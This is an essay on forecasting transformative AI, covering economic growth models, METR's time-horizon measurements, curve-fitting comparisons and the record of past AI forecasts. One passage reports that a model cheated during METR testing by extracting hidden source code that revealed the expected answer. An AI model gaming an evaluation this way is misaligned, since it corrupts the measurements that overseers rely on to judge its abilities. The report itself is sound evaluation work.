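Roodman's analysis of American research spending from 1930 to 2015 implies that *q* is about 0.25. At that value, doubling all past investment would improve technology by only 19%, which is a pessimistic view of research. Davidson uses an *r* of about 0.4 for capital (machines, buildings and so on) and 0.9 for capital and labour together. The remaining 0.1 is for land and other natural resources, which investment can't increase.

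| Situation | What investment can increase | *r* | *r* + *q* | Effect on output of doubling investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | Capital and people | 0.9 | 1.15 | × 2.2 |
| Since then | Capital | 0.4 | 0.65 | × 1.6 |
| AI can replace workers | Capital, including AI workers | 0.9 | 1.15 | × 2.2 |

In the middle row, investment alone can't make growth accelerate, and steady growth needs a rising population or some other outside help. In the bottom row, the economy can use extra output to build more workers. Davidson describes this as the old loop with AI in place of people: more ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. AI doesn't have to replace every worker to meet the condition, because *r* only has to rise above 0.75.

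The table also suggests that research getting harder was not the main reason acceleration stopped. Growth would still have accelerated for any *q* above 0.1 with *r* at 0.9, but would have stopped accelerating for any *q* below 0.6 with *r* at 0.4. For *q* between 0.1 and 0.6, whether growth accelerates depends on whether output can produce more workers.

The margin is smaller than this suggests. If natural resources accounted for 0.3 of production instead of 0.1, *r* + *q* would be 0.95 in the bottom row and AI would not cause lasting acceleration. Estimates of *q* also vary widely. Roodman's fit to the whole period since 10,000 BCE implies a *q* of about 1.25, high enough that growth should have kept accelerating even after birth rates fell. It didn't, so either that estimate is too high for modern research or the demographic explanation is incomplete. Davidson favours the first possibility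 and notes that data starting in 1000 CE give a lower figure, equivalent to a *q* of about 0.43.

We also can't infer how soon growth would reach 30% from the condition being met. Suppose machines could do all the work, so that output was proportional to capital. Growth would then equal the share of output invested times yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. If the economy invested a quarter of its output and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth of 30% would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year. Today it produces very roughly a third of that or less. AI systems and robots would have to be much more productive per dollar than today's capital, or people would have to invest a much larger share of output.

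In the growth models Davidson studied, reaching 30% annual growth could take a few decades even with AI that can replace any worker, because the economy first has to build enough of that AI. He expects it would take only years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, similarly argue that a workforce of AI systems could restore increasing returns. They review nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

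### How strong are the objections?

Many people initially dismiss growth of 30% a year as too far outside experience. Even China, helped by technology that richer countries had already developed, averaged a little under 10% during its boom. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An economist in 1400 who ruled out anything far above past growth would have been wrong about the industrial era. This is a good answer to someone who gives explosive growth no chance, but a poor reason to expect it, since two earlier tenfold increases don't guarantee a third.

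A curve that reaches infinity in finite time must fail at some point, but that doesn't tell us whether it will fail at 5% growth or at 500%. The economist Robert Solow made fun of models with such curves, saying it was one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". But many useful theories fail under extreme conditions. Von Foerster's curve was a good guide to population for decades, even though it ended in an impossibility. Some models of AI and growth avoid infinite output altogether, with growth still rising to very high rates.

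Economists who study growth don't expect anything like this. In Christensen's 2018 survey, which Davidson discusses, experts' average forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year. None of them gave even a 10% chance to average growth above 6%. Davidson has reasonable doubts about the survey. The organisers showed the experts growth data only from 1900 to 2000 and didn't ask about advanced AI. The experts also rated their own expertise on the question at only about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence about what happens if this century is like the last one, but weaker evidence about a world with AI workers.

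If explosive growth were close, early signs of it should appear in economic data. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for such signs, including whether productivity growth was rising and whether capital was receiving a larger share of income. In American data up to about 2014, five of the tests showed no sign of approaching explosive growth. The other two showed movement in that direction, but so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040. The tests are worth repeating with newer data, because the data Nordhaus used predate the current AI boom.

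Davidson finds objections about practical limits the most convincing. A few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else. Governments might restrict AI, mines and factories might take years to expand, and some experiments can't go faster however clever the researchers are. Davidson answers that removing such obstacles would bring huge rewards, and that it could be enough for one country to do it. He also notes that some businesses already grow by 30% a year, but a business can do this by hiring workers and buying supplies from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole can't do. Davidson admits that he spent little time on these limits, and his response to them is probably the weakest part of his case.

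### A date or a possibility?

We can't predict when transformative AI will arrive by extending the history of world output, even if only AI could cause the explosive growth that the curve predicts by the 2040s. Roodman's model assumes that more output leads to more workers, which has not been true for over a century. It would become true again if AI could replace workers, so the model might describe growth after such AI exists.

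Davidson's own forecast therefore depends mainly on evidence about AI. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job that a top human worker can do remotely, and a 60% chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. He warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60% overall, and that he was firm only that the chance is above 10%. The 45% came from forecasts made before the rapid AI progress of the past few years. Someone who is now almost sure that such AI will exist by 2080 would, by the same reasoning, put the chance of explosive growth close to 60% without changing their view of economic history.

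The long record supports only the claim that explosive growth can't be dismissed. Growth rates have changed enormously before, and Kremer's loop gives a plausible reason why AI could change them again. That is enough to answer someone who rejects a forecast of rapid change just because growth has been steady for 150 years. But the record doesn't make 2047, 2075 or any other year a cautious forecast, because reasonable changes to the model move the date by decades, and the date depends on a feedback loop that AI would first have to restore.

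## Where do current AI trends lead if nothing unexpected happens?

Economic history gives no reliable date for transformative AI, so many forecasters look at trends in AI itself. They can track inputs, such as the computing power ("compute") that companies use to train models, or what the models can do. If the best-known measure of ability keeps rising at its latest pace, AI will be able to do a year-long software task by 2028. Other reasonable extrapolations give dates as late as 2030, and AI at this level might still not be transformative.

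### Compute and efficiency

According to the AI safety textbook, training compute has grown fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it doubles every six months and grows about four-billion-fold in 16 years. Researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency, so a model needs less compute to reach the same performance. The two gains multiply, so if compute grew fourfold in a year and efficiency doubled, developers would get results that would have taken eight times the starting compute with the old methods.

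Gains in efficiency may also depend on growth in compute, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Becker and two colleagues built a simple model in which all gains in efficiency ultimately rely on compute. In that model, slower growth in compute can delay AI milestones substantially. Becker says the assumption may be too strong, and he now expects AI to reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown in compute has time to matter.

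Inputs are easier to measure than ability, but we can use an input trend to predict a date only if we know how much input transformative AI needs. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this kind of forecast to watching a pot of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F. Although the water isn't bubbling yet, we can predict that it will because we know it boils at 212°F, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

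### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of ability. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

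chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, and 99% of the time on tasks 1/99 as long. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

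The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

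METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had timed only five of those 31, so METR estimated the rest. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from about three to twelve hours.

Models soon became too capable for this set to measure reliably as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

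Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person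 about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

That pace is about tenfold a year. It fits the earlier measurements reasonably well, since going from five hours in late 2025 to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at 3.6 months each. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do show signs of improvement, though. A year earlier, METR's staff would have rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". METR has too few of these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving.

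### From five hours to a working year

To get from five hours in late 2025 to a working year of about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 400-fold, which means doubling about 8.6 times. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, this takes five years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes 2.6 years.

METR's own data give different doubling times depending on the first year included.

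| Basis for the trend | Doubling time | Years from late 2025 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original rounded figure | 7 months | 5.0 | Late 2030 |
| Data since 2019 | 196 days | 4.6 | Mid-2030 |
| Data since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 | Around the start of 2029 |
| Data since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 | Around the start of 2028 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.6 | Mid-2028 |

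Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the forecast date forward by two and a half years, using the same measurements and method. The longer record may mix two different rates of progress, so it may not be safer to extend, as a longer record normally would be. The shorter record contains only a few models.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, the whole line would move up but its slope wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with several treatments of the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts the projected date by only about four months at the latest pace. The trend could still be biased if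 METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the true trend would be steeper.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR expanded its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The definition of a time horizon matters even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR hired. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by the usual definition over the same period.

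### Would a year-long horizon be transformative?

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and its reasons apply to longer horizons too. METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a 2,000-hour task is one that would take a newcomer a working year. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks also come from a few technical fields and are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

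In November 2026, Hong gave six AI models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. He estimates that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His estimates from METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer.

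If the gap stayed at 41-fold, it would add only about 19 months at the latest pace, the time needed for 5.4 doublings. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, progress on real work will be slower than METR's trend, and we can't use that trend to predict when AI will do a year of ordinary work. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that real work has a slower trend. Employees may also give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down the internal horizon even if ability were growing quickly.

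### Epoch's test of eight curves

All the dates in the table assume that the doubling time stays constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether other curves predict AI progress better. It used four measures of ability:

- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number
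- an index of results on several mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line, which means a constant doubling time because the curves describe the logarithm of the horizon. The fastest was a hyperbola. The others included a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

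Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which simulates a forecaster who sees the results one at a time. Suppose a test's scores at six-month intervals are 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60. A forecaster who has seen only the first three fits a straight line and predicts 40 and 50 for the next two, missing by 5 and 10. After seeing the fourth score, the forecaster refits the line, predicts 55 for the fifth, and misses by 5. Epoch did this with every curve and compared the curves' average errors, mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead.

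The pair of lines did best overall on METR's horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

Epoch suggests the difference comes from training. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and those subjects dominate the three measures that sped up. WeirdML also involves code, but it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have had little reason to train for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a real acceleration.

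The agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three unrelated measures would be. Becker doubts that reinforcement learning caused the change in METR's trend around 2024. He mentions luck as a possible explanation, since METR had only about 20 effective data points. He also notes that some of the harder tasks let an AI check its score repeatedly as it works, which may favour AI over people. Another possible explanation is that METR's short and long tasks come from different collections. If success on the long tasks depends more sharply on ability, steadily improving models would seem to improve faster as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

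### Why the data don't fix one growth rate

Epoch also tested whether each top-ranked curve stayed on top by removing one observation at a time, or a short run of them, and comparing the curves again. Any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. On each of the three accelerating measures, several curves that bend upward did well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar result with a different statistical method. In that analysis, four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

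A simple calculation shows how this can happen. It starts with a horizon of five hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, then compares three cases, in which each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach 40 hours | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 9.8 months | 1.8 years |
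| The same | 10.8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% longer | 11.9 months | 3.8 years |

The fastest and slowest cases reach a 40-hour horizon only two months apart, a gap that ordinary differences between models could easily hide. They reach 2,000 hours two years apart. METR found earlier that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that doesn't settle which case is right, because most of the faster growth came near the end of that period or after it.

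### What "no surprises" assumes

A smooth trend can depend on researchers finding new methods. The trend in AI progress continued, and even sped up, because they developed reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the trend at the start of 2024 could not have drawn Epoch's second line, because companies had not yet released any of these models.

If researchers only scaled up existing methods, progress would slow whenever a method ran short of data, money or problems to practise on. Extrapolating the overall trend therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods before the old ones slow down. That assumption is reasonable for a field with a long run of successes, but it is easy to overlook when the extrapolation is described as "no surprises".

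*METR Time Horizons* shows how scaling a recent method can temporarily speed up progress. It estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If that share starts at 1% and total compute grows fourfold a year, raising the share to 50% in one year multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 200. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total compute. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

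A forecaster should also check whether spending can keep up with the trend. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be 256 times larger in four years. Better chips would provide part of the increase, and investors would have to pay for the rest. The forecaster must also decide whether to count AI's own contribution to research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined at one company. If AI has already begun to speed up research, the recent trend includes some of that help, but a forecast with a constant doubling time assumes that AI won't speed up progress any further.

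### Becker's case for straight lines

Becker knows that the trend line reflects many separate innovations but still thinks it is the best place to start, mainly because progress seems to have a similar slope in very different kinds of work, even where the levels are far apart. He relies on METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons for areas including scientific questions, self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The data were noisy but, taken together, pointed to similar exponential trends.

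If AI's abilities are improving at similar rates, weakness in one area means a delay. For example, if AI's horizon for some kind of work is a sixteenth of its horizon for software, it is four doublings behind, which is two years at one doubling every six months. Becker starts from the belief that writing quality and research taste are improving about as fast as other abilities, with doubling times of three to seven months, though he says he doesn't literally think all the rates are equal.

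Becker's distinction between two kinds of training explains why the two trends might differ. Pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, improves almost all of its abilities. Later training targets particular skills, because companies have to build practice problems for each one. Becker suggests, very informally, that general ability might double every six months while companies push chosen fields ahead faster. At six months per doubling, going from five hours to 2,000 takes 4.3 years, which leads to early 2030. The slower, longer trend is therefore a better guide to AI's effect on the whole economy, and the faster one to its effect on software and AI research.

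The regularity that impresses Becker may come partly from people choosing which graphs to share. A reader of his post quotes Gordon Moore's remark that "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything about semiconductors that looks straight on a logarithmic chart. AI forecasters can also choose among many measures, and the ones that make straight lines get the most attention. METR's horizon is less vulnerable to this objection than most measures, because METR published its method in March 2025 and the horizon has kept growing exponentially since.

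### Can anyone chart ability at all?

In 2021, Karnofsky doubted that AI's abilities would follow a trend that forecasters could extrapolate. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably distinguish dogs from cats, he noted, so AI may not conveniently pass a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam the next, and so on up to Nobel-level research. It might instead match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show little sign of being able to do science until very late. Even a child's development would be hard to extrapolate if we had never seen an adult. He also found that AI researchers disagreed completely about which results were impressive.

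Karnofsky considered the possibility that AI would do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, but he expected that this too might be confusing to forecast from. METR's time horizon follows roughly that progression, at least for software, and it has been regular enough to extrapolate. So Karnofsky was too pessimistic about whether a useful trend could exist. His objection that experts would disagree about what to plot on the vertical axis has held up better.

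Ability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% on a test is the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%. The ECI has a similar problem because the size of a point depends on a statistical model and an arbitrary choice of scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it makes no sense to say that one model is 1% more capable than another. Even the order depends on the mix of tests, since Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software.

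Hours look like a natural unit, but they measure people's time on the task. The table uses the estimates from METR and Cotra.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | – | – |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 61 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 93 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 106 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 720 minutes | 400 | 1.2 |

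The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier AI progress combined when measured in minutes, but only slightly larger than the step from Sonnet 3.7 to o3 when measured in doublings. We can't determine from the measurements alone which description is right, so a statement such as "AI became twice as capable this year" has no clear meaning.

The choice of scale also affects dates, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 400 minutes longer. If the horizon kept gaining minutes at that rate, it would take about 62 years to reach 2,000 hours. But we can check which scale gives better forecasts, and a scale of doublings has a much better record. The lack of a natural unit is therefore a stronger objection to claims about how much AI has improved than to a forecast of when the horizon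 will reach 2,000 hours.

Forecasters can avoid some of the problem by predicting events that people can recognise without a scale, such as an AI system designing a test that METR decides to use. These events are closer to what matters for transformative AI, but they are much harder to extrapolate. For that task, METR has only two grades, a year apart and both in words rather than numbers, so forecasters can't fit a trend line to them.

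## Have forecasts based on AI trends been too low or too high?

Since 2022, forecasts that extended AI's long-run trend have usually been somewhat too low. They still came closer than forecasts of slower progress, which were mostly too low, and forecasts of much faster progress, which were mostly too high. Nearly all of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and there is much less evidence about forecasts of useful work.

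### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra later explained that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected progress had recently sped up, so she guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

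In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The margin of error was so wide that Cotra didn't take the number literally, but she was impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks (those estimated to take people more than eight hours) at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it. On 5 March she raised her guess for the year-end horizon to over 100 hours.

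METR's November measurement of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, falls between her two guesses and at the top of her January range. The long-run trend was too low by about one doubling and her January guess by 0.7 doublings, while her March guess has so far been too high by at least 1.3. If the horizon keeps growing at its latest pace, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of December. That would be roughly twice her January guess and half her March guess, so the two may end up about equally wrong.

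These scores depend on very uncertain measurements. According to METR (2026), the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate when Cotra made her forecast, so the true starting point could have been above 20 hours. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler considered, the November figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The error would cancel out if it affected the January starting point equally, but METR changed its tasks in between.

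It also matters which trend Cotra might have extended. The table extrapolates from a horizon of five hours in late November 2025, using METR's doubling times for three starting years. METR published those doubling times two weeks after her forecast.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
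| 2024 | 89 days | 109 hours |

The trend since 2023 did very well, but it is hard to see how anyone could have known in January to start from 2023. The trend since 2024, which many people then called the new normal, gave about the same answer as Cotra's March guess and has the same problem.

Cotra also wonders whether horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide up a month-long project, and she suspects that most year-long software projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any length by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. But if it works even partly, the horizon could jump, and a forecast that assumes a steady doubling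 time would be too low.

### An S-curve fitted too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. Because an S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, the fit implied that horizons would at most double from their level on that date.

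We can estimate the ceiling from models released shortly before and after the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, gives METR's horizons for two of them, 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Doubling a figure between those gives a ceiling of a little over three hours. But METR had added Opus 4.5, with its horizon of about five hours, on 19 December, more than six weeks before the paper appeared. The best horizon was over three times the ceiling by February and about twelve times the ceiling by November.

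The S-curve fitted its data very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues had chosen the S-curve that minimised errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes are largest for the newest models, so those few models largely determined the shape of the curve. The hyperbola that predicted infinite world output in 1987 had the same weakness, because it was fitted to output in dollars. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

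Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability and on how well it reasons:

horizon = *c* · base · (1 + *k* · reasoning)

Here *c* and *k* are constants, and base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. When S-curves multiply like this, a new one can keep the total growing as an old one flattens, until the last one passes its midpoint. They estimated that base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026.

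This model stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and then levels off. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of six or seven hours in July 2026. If base ability had nearly stopped growing by then, better reasoning could at most double this, to roughly 13 hours. The November measurement is three times that maximum.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted S-curves too soon. That's a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were right that the data couldn't rule out a plateau, but anyone who planned for one would have been badly wrong within weeks.

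There was even a decent reason to expect slower growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this in early 2025, when the best horizon had just reached an hour, might have expected later doublings to take longer, but they became faster.

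### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had expected in about 2030 and the superforecasters in about 2035.

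The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the experts made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem. GPT-5.2 then solved five, three more than the roughly two problems implied by the median forecast of 14%. The forecast was still clearly too low, and GPT-5.2 passed it so early that it has little chance of being right about 2030. But because no model had solved more than one problem when the experts made their forecasts, they had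 no trend to extrapolate. The result is therefore evidence against the experts' judgment, but little evidence about how well an extrapolation would have done.

### Forecasts that ran too high

The founders of AI made the field's most famous failed forecasts. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, hoped a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about four decades. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research funders that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut most of its support.

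These founders had seen early programs prove theorems and play draughts, and they expected other abilities to follow quickly. Their record is a strong reason to distrust the enthusiasm of leading researchers, including today's. But they weren't extending a measured trend, so their record is only weak evidence against extrapolation.

Forecasts for 2025 provide a better test, because a trend existed and some people expected AI to beat it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by that summer on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. Commenters in tdo's thread noted that the best score rose from about 64% at publication to about 75% in August, which is roughly half of the predicted gain. The scenario's fastest curve also had the time horizon at 80% success reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was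 25 minutes in August. In December, the best horizon was only about five hours even at the much easier standard of 50% success.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from a horizon of about an hour in February would have given roughly 1 hour 45 minutes. The trend was therefore too low by about a quarter, and the fast case was too high by a factor of 3.5. The doubling time did fall, from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but by far less than the fast case required. The best models passed eight hours about six months after August.

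*AI 2027* may turn out to have been too slow in another respect. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Anthropic's own bolder forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still open. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research put the chance of that at around 6%, using its own definition of "powerful AI".

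Forecasts of how widely people will use AI have been both too high and too low. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road the following year, and there were none. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion, although part of the gap may come from an understated figure for the year before.

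### Which forecasts came closest?

The table groups the forecasts by how they compared with the trend when people made them.

| Type | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, no trend available | Panel's median expert: 14% on hard coding problems in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| Below trend | Ge and colleagues' S-curve: ceiling of a little over 3 hours | About 40 hours by November 2026 | Too low |
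| Trend | Seven-month doubling: about 1¾ hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Slightly too low |
| Trend | Data since 2019: just under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low |
| Slightly above trend | Cotra in January: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low |
| Far above trend | Fast case: 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
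| Far above trend | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench by summer 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| Far above trend | Cotra in March: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too high so far |
| Judgment, no trend available | Simon in 1965: machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Did not happen | Far too high |

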